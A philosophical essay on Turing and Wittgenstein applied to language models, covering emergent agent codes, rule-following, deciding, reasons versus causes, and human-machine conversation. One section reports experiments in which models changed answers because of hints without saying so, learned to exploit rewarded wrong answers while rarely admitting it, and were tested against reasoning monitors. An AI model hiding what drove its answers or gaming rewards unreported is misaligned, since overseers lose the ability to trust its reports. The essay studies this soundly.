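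A model may also extend a pattern wrongly. Demichelis cites an image classifier that was trained on pictures of wolves only in snow and came to label snowy landscapes as wolves. The pictures had left open what the word applied to, as pointing often does. In his view, no rule underlies our use of words, so nobody can give the machine one. But the classifier's use of the word still revealed its mistake when it was shown snow without wolves. Someone who thinks that using a word well is enough for understanding it should expect this, and should test a model on unfamiliar cases before concluding that it understands a word.

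Durt bases his doubts on the flexibility of language. In the *Tractatus* Wittgenstein had treated language as a calculus, a system in which strict rules determine every step. By the early 1930s he was saying that we very rarely use language this way, and that many of our concepts have no real definition. In §83 of the *Investigations* he describes people who play with a ball in a field, start various games without finishing them, and throw the ball about aimlessly in between. He asks whether we don't also sometimes make up the rules, or alter them, as we go along. Durt calls this creative rule-following. He does not rule out that machines could do it, but he thinks people who expect a machine to simulate it by strict rules underestimate the difficulty.

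This was a good argument against programs like Schank's, whose programmers wrote down what a restaurant is, but it works less well against language models. Wittgenstein was talking about rules that speakers could state or consult, not about the laws that govern the matter a speaker is made of. A model may compute every step by strict arithmetic and contain no definition of "game", just as a player's brain cells obey the laws of chemistry while she changes the rules of her game.

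### Signals that agents invent

Several experiments from 2026 bear on whether machines can make up rules as they go along, and on where the meaning of the resulting signs comes from. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models a rescue task. One model, the observer, sees the symptoms of an imaginary alien and can treat it, but has no list of treatments. The other, the specialist, has the list but cannot see the alien. The pairing of symptoms with treatments changes every round, so they have to keep talking. Each character they send uses up one second. Some pairs had 2,000 seconds a round and others only 150, and some could discuss what had gone wrong between rounds without using up any time.

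Pairs with plenty of time stayed with English. Under the tight limit, pairs that could talk between rounds developed codes. One pair wrote "@L12gA" for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Most attempts under the tight limit still failed, and the most successful pair saved the alien in 80 per cent of rounds. Many of the codes had reusable parts, and the models could sometimes make and read combinations they had never used before.

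Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced the observer with a newcomer that had seen up to ten rounds of the code in use, but not the discussions in which the pair agreed on it. On average, newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. They also asked questions without being told to, such as "P7?" after a message that began with P7. Llama-3.3-70B, which had never developed a code of its own, could to some extent learn one from Sonnet 4.6.

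These models do alter their rules as they go along, which answers part of Durt's doubt. Yet the codes they invent have fixed places for a face, a strength and a number of seconds, so they are closer to a calculus than the English they replace is. The newcomers also resemble St Augustine's child. Wittgenstein says in §30 that a person must already know or be able to do something before they can ask what a thing is called. The newcomers could ask about P7 because they already had English.

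A simpler game shows how such a code can go wrong. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), a sender sees four objects and must use a few meaningless letters to tell a receiver which one is the target. There are eight possible objects, each red or blue, round or square, and small or large. Both players are copies of one language model, told to develop consistent signals, and both learn the right answer after each of 200 rounds. All players see their last 20 rounds, and some also keep a private notebook. The table gives the receiver's accuracy in the last 50 rounds. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

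| Possible messages | With notebook | Without notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 76% | 58% |

When there were exactly as many messages as objects, the players had no spare signal to repair an early confusion, and it usually lasted to the end. Talebirad and colleagues ran most conditions only a few times, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The notebooks also led to wrong guesses when some senders gradually assigned old signals to new objects, because the receivers still relied on what the signals had meant.

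In §258 Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation and has no check on whether he is using the sign as before. Wittgenstein says that whatever seems right to the man will be right, so we cannot talk about "right" here. A sender with only a notebook would be in much the same position. Wrong guesses by a receiver allow us to say that the sender has changed the use of a signal.

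All these players had already learned human language. To avoid this, in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained small networks from scratch with no human text. In a ten-step game, each of two agents has one of three private states, which it sees only at the start. At every step it must choose actions that fit both its own state and its partner's, and it can send one of six signals or stay silent. Without messages, the agents acted correctly on the partner's state a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and with messages this rose to 91 per cent.

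Each of ten pairs developed its own code. When Wu and Xiao combined a sender from one pair with a receiver from another, the signals did not help on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations they led to worse results than no signal at all. A signal stood for one state rather than another only because of how a pair used it.

In a further version, each agent received a small penalty for speaking and an echo of its last message. The echo was wrong a quarter of the time. After a false echo, an agent was about 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step, and what it then sent helped its partner. To check that the agents were not just reacting to an extra input, Wu and Xiao trained others with echoes taken from a different game, which those agents learned to ignore. Each agent in another group received its own signal and its partner's in random order, without labels, and still responded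 mainly to errors in its own.

Wu and Xiao's agents, which had no words to copy, came to check whether a message had gone out as intended and to correct it when it mattered. But the researchers decided what counted as success, and an agent that failed lost only points, which it did not need. Wu and Xiao do not claim that the agents are conscious, and they leave open whether the agents have any experience.

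### Models that act

Language models now write software, operate computers and search the web, and they can complete long tasks. For example, someone may ask a model to find out why a shop's website charges some customers twice. The model searches the files, changes a line, runs a test, sees it fail, and tries something else. When it reports that it has fixed the fault, the customers' next bills will show whether it has. The model's words are part of an activity here, as words are in a language-game.

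This weakens the form-of-life objection considerably for words such as "file", "delete" and "fixed". A critic can no longer say that the model only produces sentences about repairs. The work also does not seem to depend on a human body, since a programmer at a keyboard does much the same things. Wittgenstein imagined a language-game in which someone produces information automatically and other people treat it like any other information (*Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*, volume I, §817). Penco notes that Otto Neumaier cited this remark to suggest that dealing with robots might bring them into our form of life.

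Tools do not give the model a stake in the outcome. If the repair fails, the shop loses money, but the model loses nothing that we know of. Understanding what people say does not always require such a stake. A hired interpreter may not care whether two companies reach an agreement, and she still understands every word of the negotiation. But she has things at stake elsewhere in her life, and she learned words such as "loss", "sorry" and "promise" in situations where they mattered to her. For such words, longer tasks and better tools do little to answer the objection that the model has nothing at stake.

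### How far the original texts go

Turing's writings support treating sustained good answers as grounds for saying that a machine understands, just as an examiner treats a student's answers. He never made the stronger claim that understanding is nothing more than giving such answers, and his writings do not support it. Saying that he would have credited present models with understanding is extrapolation, though a natural one. These models learned language largely without the senses that he thought, in 1948, were needed to learn it. He might have concluded that he had been wrong about what a disembodied brain can learn, or that what the models have learned falls short of what he meant by a language.

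Both sides of the present dispute attribute more to Wittgenstein than he wrote. His texts support asking what activity words belong to and refusing to look for understanding in something inner that accompanies them. But in §43 of the *Investigations* he is discussing the meaning of words, and he does not say that whatever produces the right sentences understands them. It was Dreyfus, not Wittgenstein, who claimed that nobody can program a form of life. Wittgenstein uses the expression "form of life" only five times in the *Investigations*, never to exclude machines. In one of those passages (Part II, section i), he asks whether only those who can talk can hope, and answers that only those who have mastered the use of a language can. He does not say whether everyone who has mastered it can hope.

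## What it is to decide

Engineers readily say that a language model repairing a shop's website has to decide which file to open first, but people call several different things deciding. One is settling a question by a procedure, as when a chess program decides whether a position is checkmate by going through the possible moves and finding that none saves the king. Another is picking one of several permitted steps, as when the program has thirty legal moves and chooses one. A third is making up one's mind for a reason, as when the program's human opponent decides to offer a draw because she has a train to catch. Hilbert's decision problem was about the first kind, but Turing and Wittgenstein also had a good deal to say about the other two.

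These are easy to confuse with one another. Bodon (2023), in *L'interaction humain-machine à la lumière de Turing et Wittgenstein*, calls a request for a poem about the Forth Bridge undecidable for a machine, because no algorithm fixes what to write. But such a request has no correct yes-or-no answer for a procedure to find. Many poems would be acceptable, and the machine has to produce one of them, which language models do readily. Bodon also says that a self-driving car would face undecidability if it had a rule never to harm anyone and could only hit a pedestrian or crash. The car's problem is different again, because it has a rule it can't obey.

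### Picking a permitted step

The choice machines that Turing set aside in 1936 stop at certain points until "some arbitrary choice has been made by an external operator". He had in mind machines for working with axioms. At each stage of looking for a proof, one can usually apply any of several axioms and rules, and the rules do not determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* calls this choice the operator's "decision", but Turing's word "arbitrary" is more exact because the operator needs no reason for the choice.

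Turing also explained how to do without the operator. If every choice is between two possibilities, 0 and 1, a list of choices determines a proof, and one can turn the list into a whole number by writing a 1 in front of it and reading the result in binary. The choices 1, 0, 1 become 1101, which is 13. An automatic machine can then carry out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on, and will eventually reach every proof. It doesn't need to choose because it tries every possibility. This can take a long time, since there are more than a million ways of making twenty such choices.

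By 1950 Turing was interested in machines that choose well. He pointed out that a logical system permits a very large number of steps at each stage, and that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", not between a sound and a fallacious one (p. 458). From "It is raining" one may validly infer "It is raining or the moon is made of cheese", and one can keep adding "or" clauses without making a mistake. To avoid such pointless inferences, Turing proposed giving the machine instructions about which rules to apply first. One example is an instruction not to use a slower method if another has been proved quicker. A teacher might supply some of these instructions, and the machine might work out others from experience.

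With such an instruction, one step can be better than another even though the rules of logic permit both. If the machine records which methods have been quick, it can also print that record when someone asks why it used one method and not another. Its choice is then no longer arbitrary, though this is still a long way from offering a draw because of a train.

### Chance and the appearance of free will

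A machine can also pick by chance. Turing describes digital computers with a random element, which can be instructed, for example, to throw a die and store the result (p. 438). He notes that people sometimes say such a machine has free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. An observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π behaves much the same way.

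Turing thought chance was useful in searching for solutions. His example is finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (p. 459). One can start at 51 and work upwards, or try numbers at random. With the random method, one doesn't have to remember which numbers one has tried, and one can't get stuck in a long stretch without solutions. Working upwards is faster in this example, because the only solution is 81, which comes up on the thirty-first try, whereas random picking would take about 150 tries on average. But Turing was arguing about problems with many solutions, and he thought learning was one of these, because many different ways of behaving would satisfy a teacher.

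In his 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He suggested that the feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that people may really have free will but nothing in their behaviour reveals it. In the second case, a machine that imitates them, however well, is "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities. In either case the machine must *appear* to have free will, and he suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Even this was unnecessary, he said, since it is easy to design machines that seem random to anyone who doesn't know how they work.

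Turing left out a third possibility, which Hume and many later philosophers have defended. On their view, people act freely when they do what they want without anyone forcing them, whether or not their actions have causes. A roulette wheel therefore adds nothing to their freedom. If a man always pays his debts and his friends are sure he will pay the next one, his payment is as much his own decision as that of someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to pay, and probably more so.

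Wittgenstein's remarks on the will also suggest that deciding is not a matter of chance. He says in the *Philosophical Investigations* that one might say voluntary movement is "marked by the absence of surprise" (§628), and that we can often predict what a man will do from his expression of a decision (§632). Deciding makes people easier to predict, at least for those they tell. An unpredictable machine resembles someone who has not yet made up his mind, or who never says what he is going to do.

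Turing made better use of surprise in answering Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In the 1951 talk Turing agreed that, apart from faults, a machine does only what we order. But he denied that we need to know what our orders will lead to, just as one can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its programmer had not expected, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. This is a fair description of a good chess move that no programmer foresaw, but it does not follow that the machine had reasons for the move. In 1950 Turing also admitted that machines often surprised him because he had calculated in a "hurried, slipshod fashion" (p. 450).

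### When the light is red and green

Turing's best example of making up one's mind comes in his reply to an argument that people cannot be machines (p. 452). A driver has a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault makes both lights come on together. She may decide that it is safest to stop, which may cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct to cover every eventuality, even just those involving traffic lights.

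Turing was answering roughly this argument: anyone who lived entirely by a fixed set of rules would be a mere machine, but nobody has a complete set of rules to live by, and therefore people are not machines. The conclusion does not follow, because something might be a machine without regulating its life by rules. By the same reasoning, Rex would be a dog if he were a poodle, but he is not a poodle, so he is not a dog.

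The argument improves if we replace "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a man's body. Turing accepted that any machine of this sort obeys such laws, so if no laws governed what people do, people would not be machines. But the argument then needs the premise that there are no such laws, which nobody has established. We look for laws of nature by observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say we had searched enough.

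Turing's reply defeats the argument but does not show that people are machines, and he did not claim that it did. It also separates the question of why the driver's foot moved from the question of why she decided to stop. If physiologists found complete laws of her behaviour and could have predicted that she would brake, those laws would explain the movement of her foot. But if a passenger asked why she had stopped, she would say that stopping was safer, without mentioning the laws.

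### Orders that jam

A traffic light that is red and green at once in effect orders the driver both to stop and to go. Turing and Wittgenstein spent several meetings in 1939 on contradictory orders and rules like this, and they agreed about the simple case of a single order that contradicts itself. Lupacchini, quoting the students' notes, reports that Turing said the natural response to the order "*p* and not-*p*" is to be dissatisfied with whatever is done, and that Wittgenstein said we most naturally compare a contradiction to something that jams.

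Turing and Wittgenstein disagreed about contradictions that nobody has noticed. Wittgenstein denied that a contradiction is a germ that shows the whole system is ill. He gave the example of rules for moving chess pieces that do not mention the edge of the board. Turing remarked that the teacher would not jump off the board but the pupil might. When Wittgenstein asked what harm a hidden contradiction could do, Turing said that a bridge might fall when people applied the system. Wittgenstein replied that bridges fall because somebody has a law of nature wrong or has made a mistake in a calculation.

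Wittgenstein granted that one might be able to derive any conclusion in a system like Frege's, which contained a contradiction. His advice was, "Well then, just don't draw any conclusions from a contradiction." Turing answered that this would not be enough, since one could still reach any conclusion without going through the contradiction.

Turing was right. Suppose an engineer's system lets him prove that a beam is safe and, by a separate route, that it is not.

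| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The beam is safe | First route |
| 2 | Either the beam is safe or it can carry a thousand tons | Line 1 |
| 3 | The beam is not safe | Second route |
| 4 | The beam can carry a thousand tons | Lines 2 and 3 |

Line 2 follows from line 1 because "either A or B" is true whenever A is. Line 4 follows because if one of two statements is true and the first is not, the second must be. None of the four lines is a contradiction, so the engineer has followed Wittgenstein's advice and still proved nonsense. Forbidding him to continue once he has written down both a statement and its opposite would not help much either. The reasoning behind line 3 also lets him prove "If the beam is safe, it can carry a thousand tons", since logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. From this and line 1 he can conclude that the beam can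 carry a thousand tons, without ever writing down that it is not safe.

Blocking every such route requires weakening the ordinary rules of inference, as logicians have since done in systems designed to tolerate contradictions. One cannot rely on finding a contradiction in advance, because whether a list of axioms leads to one is undecidable for first-order logic. Wittgenstein's remark about bridges also fails, because the engineer has used no false law of nature and has taken only steps the system permits. He would notice that a thousand tons is absurd, but he might not notice an error if the system gave him twelve tons when the beam could bear only ten.

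Wittgenstein was concerned instead with what kind of failure a contradiction is. He told the class that we avoid contradictions to avoid ambiguity, "that place from which you can go in every direction". Wittgenstein's *Lectures on Philosophy* (1979), the notes of his earlier classes, contains a similar thought from 1932–33, that if rules contradicted one another, "we should simply no longer call certain of them rules". The faulty light gives the driver no instruction, rather than false information about traffic, so she has to find some other way of deciding what to do. Likewise, when Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system, people did not go back and correct their grocery bills. They had not relied on the system to do their sums, so the discovery gave them no reason to distrust the results.

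Wittgenstein had a good answer to someone who thinks that a contradiction in the foundations undermines all the arithmetic built on them, but no answer to someone who uses the faulty system itself to design a bridge. In 1932–33 he said that talk of a hidden contradiction makes no sense where we have no method of looking for one, and that to find a contradiction is to construct it. But a beam designed with the faulty system may break before anyone constructs the contradiction.

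Turing's later remarks are more relaxed. In the 1949 discussion at Manchester, he said that a machine may be bad with incompatible things, but that when it reaches a contradiction, it has "a mechanism to go back" and look at what led to it. When Jefferson asked whether human beings do this kind of thing, Turing replied, "Yes – mathematicians." Sensible people do this when a calculation gets stuck, and Wittgenstein would not have objected to it. But it helps only once a contradiction has appeared, and Turing's 1939 objection concerned contradictions that remain hidden.

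In 1950 Turing moved further towards Wittgenstein's view. He describes a learning machine whose logic lacks the usual "hierarchy of types", which Russell had used to block the contradiction about classes. Such a machine need not commit the fallacies that the hierarchy prevents, he says, any more than we are bound to fall over unfenced cliffs (pp. 457–458). It could follow a practical instruction to use only classes connected with those its teacher has mentioned, which works like "Do not go too near the edge". Turing still accepted that a logic without the hierarchy allows these fallacies, but he now thought that good habits could partly replace the formal safeguard.

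### A decision at every step

Cases like the faulty light are rare. When somebody continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the rule does not conflict with itself and seems to leave nothing open. Yet Wittgenstein writes in §186 that it would almost be more correct to say that every step needs a new decision than that it needs a new intuition. But in §219 he says, "When I obey a rule, I do not choose. I obey the rule *blindly*." At first sight, these remarks conflict over whether following a rule involves decisions.

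The two remarks answer different mistakes. In §186 Wittgenstein is answering someone who thinks the pupil needs a new insight at each number to see what the order requires. An insight has to be into something, and he has argued that neither the teacher's meaning nor any formula contains the next step in a way that would help. "Decision" is a better word because someone who decides is not reporting anything already there. But he says only "almost", because people who write 1002 after 1000 do not usually decide to.

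In §219 Wittgenstein says that a person following a familiar rule acts blindly, by which he means without consulting anything further, though not carelessly. She does not survey several possible numbers and select one. She could have doubted in some circumstances, but it does not follow that she did (§213). In §212 Wittgenstein imagines that someone he is afraid of orders him to continue the series. He acts quickly, with perfect certainty, and the lack of reasons does not trouble him. Both remarks rest on the fact that the person has no further reason for the step. Wittgenstein uses this fact in §186 against the idea of a guiding insight, and he adds in §219 that nobody normally feels the lack of one.

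A person following a rule differs from Turing's choice machine, which has to wait for the operator at an open point. Wittgenstein says that we do not feel we must always wait for the rule's nod or whisper, in suspense about what it will tell us next (§223). Someone who did wait like this at every number would be acting on inspiration and could not teach the technique to anyone else (§232).

The same person can say that she wrote 1002 because the order was to add 2. If asked why adding 2 to 1000 gives 1002, she may count on her fingers. If someone keeps asking, she will run out of answers. Wittgenstein says in §217 that when he has no justifications left, he has hit bedrock, his spade turns back, and he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

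Bodon takes this to mean that people arbitrarily decide to stop giving justifications, and concludes that a machine that obeys instructions it cannot justify is doing what people ultimately do. The comparison holds at bedrock, but a person can usually give two or three good reasons before reaching it, and a pocket calculator cannot give any. "Arbitrarily" is also the wrong word. The operator of a choice machine could equally well pick 0 or 1, but for the person who writes 1002, 1004 would have been wrong, even though her reasons for saying so come to an end.

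### Reasons and causes

Someone who has run out of reasons may still be able to answer "Why?" by giving a cause. Wittgenstein illustrates the difference with an example in the *Blue Book* (pp. 14–15). One person shows another a coloured sample, says that this colour is called red, and later tells him to paint a red patch. Asked why he used this colour, the painter gives a reason if he points to the sample and says that the patch matches it. He gives a cause if he says instead that he saw the sample while hearing the word "red", so that the colour now comes to mind whenever he hears it.

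A statement of a cause is a hypothesis that rests on a number of agreeing observations. Stating one's reason involves no such hypothesis, and a person can give his reason for painting a patch without first watching himself paint several. In 1932–33 Wittgenstein said, "Causes may be discovered by experiments, but experiments do not produce reasons." He applies this to reading aloud in §169 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. Experiments establish what causes what, so we could not simply feel the letters causing us to speak, though we are tempted to say we do. It would be better to say that the letters are our reason for reading as we do, since we point to them if someone asks us to justify our reading.

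The *Blue Book* defines giving a reason as showing "a way which leads to this action". *The Chain of Reasons* connects this with the fact that reasons answer the question "Why?", so it must be possible to put them into words. Wittgenstein distinguishes two ways of giving a reason. If the painter picked up the sample and copied it, he describes the way he actually went. If he painted the patch automatically and compared it with the sample only when somebody asked, he describes a way that *would* lead to the patch, which Wittgenstein calls a justification *post hoc*, or after the event. Both are reasons for painting the patch that colour, but only the first explains how he came to paint it.

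Wittgenstein told his class in 1932–33 that somebody's reason for entering a lecture room may be nothing more than the one he gives when asked. That is often true, but a person can have a good reason for an action, and perform the action, without having acted for that reason. Suppose a student goes to a lecture that interests her, knowing that a man she likes will also be there. When a friend asks why she went, she mentions the subject, but the friend may suspect that the man was her real reason. Donald Davidson built an influential objection on such cases in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). According to Davidson, her real reason is the one that caused her to go, and most philosophers of action have since agreed with him.

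The friend's suspicion seems to be partly about causes. She could test it by seeing whether the student still goes when the man is away. But no experiment could show that an interest in the subject is a good reason to go to a lecture, and somebody who doubted that would need an explanation of what lectures are for. Wittgenstein's distinction holds if it is between what justifies an action and what moved the person to do it, but not if it implies that people's own accounts of what moves them are always authoritative.

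### Saying what one will do

People also announce decisions before they act on them. In §588 Wittgenstein compares several remarks about leaving. "I am revolving the decision to go away to-morrow" may describe a state of mind. A guest who says he is leaving tomorrow because his holidays end then has an intention, but may never have decided to leave. In suitable surroundings, such as the end of a quarrel, someone who says "All right! Then I leave to-morrow!" makes the decision by saying so, rather than reporting one he has just made inwardly.

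In §631 someone predicts that he is about to take two powders and that half an hour later he will be sick. He bases the second prediction on what he knows about the powders, but he doesn't base the first on anything he has noticed about himself. In §627 Wittgenstein considers a man who decides to pull a bell at five o'clock and who describes what follows as "when it strikes 5, my arm makes this movement". This description is wrong because it treats the man as an onlooker, when in fact he raises his arm and does not wait to see whether it goes up.

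Some intentions need no words. Wittgenstein says in §647 that a cat stalking a bird shows the natural expression of an intention. At Manchester in 1949, the philosopher Dorothy Emmet asked whether a machine could be given a purpose, and Turing answered that purpose is the "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". That description fits the cat reasonably well, as it does a program that tries one repair after another until a test passes, but not the guest at the end of the quarrel, because he has enabled his hosts to hold him to his word.

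Language models often write that they will do something. If a model writes "I'll run the tests before changing anything" and then runs them, its user can rely on that sentence as they would on a colleague's announcement. The model did not need to observe its own past behaviour first, so in this respect its sentence resembles the remark about taking the powders. But a colleague who says this and then does something else will usually feel that she owes an explanation, and may say that she changed her mind. If the model skips the tests without comment, its user may wonder whether it had formed an intention or had only written what programmers usually write at that point.

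### The reasons language models give

Current models often write out a line of reasoning before they answer. Developers present this text as the model's thinking, so readers take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. The model that added 36 and 59 by one method and described another gave its explanation afterwards. Reasoning written beforehand might seem more trustworthy, because the model can draw on it when producing the answer. Several experiments in 2025 tested whether readers can trust it.

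Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply a result of brevity.

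In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in artificial settings where they were rewarded for choosing a wrong answer marked by a hint. The models learned to exploit this in more than 99 per cent of cases. In five of the six settings, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints. They asked models to compare two things, such as the release dates of two films, then swapped the two and asked again in a separate conversation. A model that answers no to "Did the first film come out later?" should answer yes when the films are swapped. The researchers asked each question repeatedly so that an occasional slip would not count. Some models consistently answered no to both versions, or yes to both, and gave a plausible argument each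 time.

| Model | Pairs of questions with this pattern |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written reasoning | 0.04% |

DeepSeek R1 does very well in this table, although it left out the hint more often than not in the other experiment. The experiments measure different failures. Arcuschin and colleagues could catch a model only when its arguments led to incompatible answers, but a model that follows a professor's opinion without saying so may be consistent. The low figures therefore do not show that the written reasoning is complete. Newer models have replaced all of those in both experiments, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

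In Wittgenstein's terms, these experiments discovered causes. Adding the hint changed the answer, which nobody could have learned by reading the model's argument. Like the schoolbook account of 36 + 59, the argument may still be a good reason for the answer. It misleads only readers who mistake an after-the-fact justification for an account of how the model reached its answer.

People also leave out causes when they explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When asked why, the shoppers cited the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. This casts doubt on the remark in the *Blue Book* that we know our motives and only conjecture causes. It also means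 that leaving out a cause is not enough to show that a model has no reasons, unless we are prepared to say that the shoppers had none either.

Written reasoning is more reliable when the model cannot manage without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments with hints, but made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to work through several steps to benefit from them. The models then wrote those steps down where a reader could see them. Similarly, if someone cannot multiply two long numbers in her head, her written working is how she reaches the answer, whereas a calculating prodigy may write out the steps just to please the teacher.

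When a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, reading them is a good way to find out how it got there. Otherwise, finding out takes experiments. Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application and outputs the explanation that her debts are too high for her income. A clerk can check this justification against the figures and may find it sound. To find out whether the debts caused the refusal, he has to resubmit the application with smaller debts, and then with the original debts and a different postcode. If only the new postcode changes the answer, the refusal depended on her postcode, even though her debts were a good reason to refuse her.

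## How meaning arises in conversation between people and computers

The clerk who resubmits a loan application with a different postcode is investigating the bank's model, but most people who use language models simply talk to them. Suppose a student asks a model to shorten "it", meaning the title of her essay, and the model cuts the essay by half. She writes that she meant the title, and the model shortens that instead. The wrong guess was useful because it showed her that her request was unclear. Bodon thinks meaning in conversations with machines generally arises this way, whether or not the machine understands anything.

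### Bodon's argument

According to Bodon, a person understands a sentence intuitively and in context, while a machine turns it into symbols and calculates. Nobody has ever produced a perfect common language into which both could translate, and Bodon thinks nobody needs to, because people don't share one with each other either. He cites Wittgenstein, who asked his class in 1939 whether having the same page of rules in mind would guarantee that two people applied them in the same way. It would not, yet people mostly agree in what they do.

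According to Bodon, a person and a machine can likewise take a rule in different ways and still make it effective together, because each responds to what the other has just done. The general rule he proposes for such exchanges is roughly that the two should act so that they can follow up their actions coherently.

In §454 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that an arrow points only through the use a living being makes of it. On a road sign "→" gives a direction, and in logic it means "implies". The shape matters too, since a circle would make a poor road sign. When someone talks with a chatbot, she writes in ordinary words, and the program converts them into symbols and returns an answer. She judges whether the answer fits what she meant and rewords her question if it doesn't. Bodon concludes that both sides help to give the signs their meaning and that the exchange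 is a social activity. He adds that it is never isolated, because conversations with machines feed a growing collective record that influences how people talk to one another.

None of this requires the machine to have a mind, so Bodon divides responsibility between the machine and people. The machine can cause harm, and people can call it good or bad, as they would a tool that works well or badly. But the reasons come from people, and only they can explain why the machine has its rules. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016 after some users deliberately trained it to. Tay caused the messages to appear, but it had learned everything in them from people.

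### Turing's sample dialogue

Bodon bases much of his account of the difference between people and machines on a short dialogue that Turing made up in 1950 (pp. 434–435). An interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the player gives 105621. Finally, the interrogator sets a chess problem in which he has only a king, on its starting square, and the player has a king facing it and a rook in the corner. After fifteen seconds the player moves the rook the length of the board and correctly announces mate.

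Turing doesn't say who is answering the questions in his dialogue. Bodon assumes it is a machine, and takes the dialogue to show which questions machines can handle. He calls adding and finding a checkmate decidable because there are procedures for them, and he says the answerer refuses to write a poem because that request is undecidable.

But a request for a poem is not a yes-or-no question, and Turing noted (p. 445) that the known limits of machines concern yes-or-no questions, not ones like "What do you think of Picasso?" Bodon concedes in a note that ChatGPT could already write about the Forth Bridge, but he complains that its lines repeated themselves and sometimes failed to rhyme. Those are faults in the poems, but someone who asks for a sonnet and gets a bad one has still received an answer.

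In the imitation game, a machine can sensibly decline to write a sonnet, because many people would decline as well. Its refusal is therefore not good evidence that it can't write one. The machine in Turing's oral examination has written a sonnet and can defend its first line.

The sum is also less straightforward than Bodon makes it seem. The right answer is 105721, not 105621. Bodon notices the mistake and says it may be a trick, but he then says that the machine answers the calculating questions perfectly. People often make this kind of mistake. In the tens column, 5, 6 and a carried 1 make 12, and a person who forgets to carry the 1 from that 12 will write 6 instead of 7 in the hundreds column and get every other digit right. If a machine gave this answer, it was probably imitating a person, since Turing expected machines to make deliberate mistakes in the game. The thirty-second pause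 before the answer also fits this explanation.

Bodon also says that Turing's machine works out the reply a human being would most probably give. Turing's own phrase, "answers that would naturally be given by a man" (p. 435), means something different. The most probable answer to Turing's sum is 105721, since most people with thirty seconds and a pencil get it right, but a wrong answer can be just as natural. An interrogator might well become suspicious of a player who always gave the most common reply to questions about favourite colours, pets and the weather. Bodon's description fits language models better, because they calculate how probable each continuation is, though the software that runs them often picks among the likely ones partly by chance.

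He then attributes to both Turing and Wittgenstein the view that understanding someone rests on probable inference, so that I understand your words if I can predict when you will use them. Prediction helps people follow one another, but a predictable use of a word can still be incorrect. For example, a teacher may be able to predict exactly which word a pupil will misuse.

Bodon also compares Turing's child machine with Augustine's picture of learning what things are called, in §1 of the *Investigations*, as if Wittgenstein accepted that picture. But Wittgenstein quotes it to criticise it. In the same section, somebody hands a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds the colour beside "red" on a chart, and counts to five, taking out one apple for each number. Nothing in the shop is called "five", and the word gets its sense from the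 counting. This example would have served Bodon better than Augustine does, because the slip works through what the shopkeeper does with it.

Without any of these points, Bodon can still claim that a person and a machine can settle what words mean in an exchange by responding to each other, even if they share no inner interpretation. The student and her title are a small example. But his general rule is too weak, because two people can talk at cross purposes for an hour, each following up the other's remarks coherently, and we would not say that they had understood each other. A more demanding test is whether misunderstandings come to light, and who has to notice and correct them.

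### ELIZA and the patient listener

Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for key words and filled in a stored pattern. A remark about somebody's brother might bring the reply "Tell me more about your family." When it found no key word, it could reply with a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Bodon recounts that people became emotionally attached to these conversations, and he uses the program to illustrate the difference between handling sentences and understanding them.

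Weizenbaum had the program play a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If someone tells a therapist that she went for a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker makes this assumption herself, so the program needed neither a purpose nor any information about boats.

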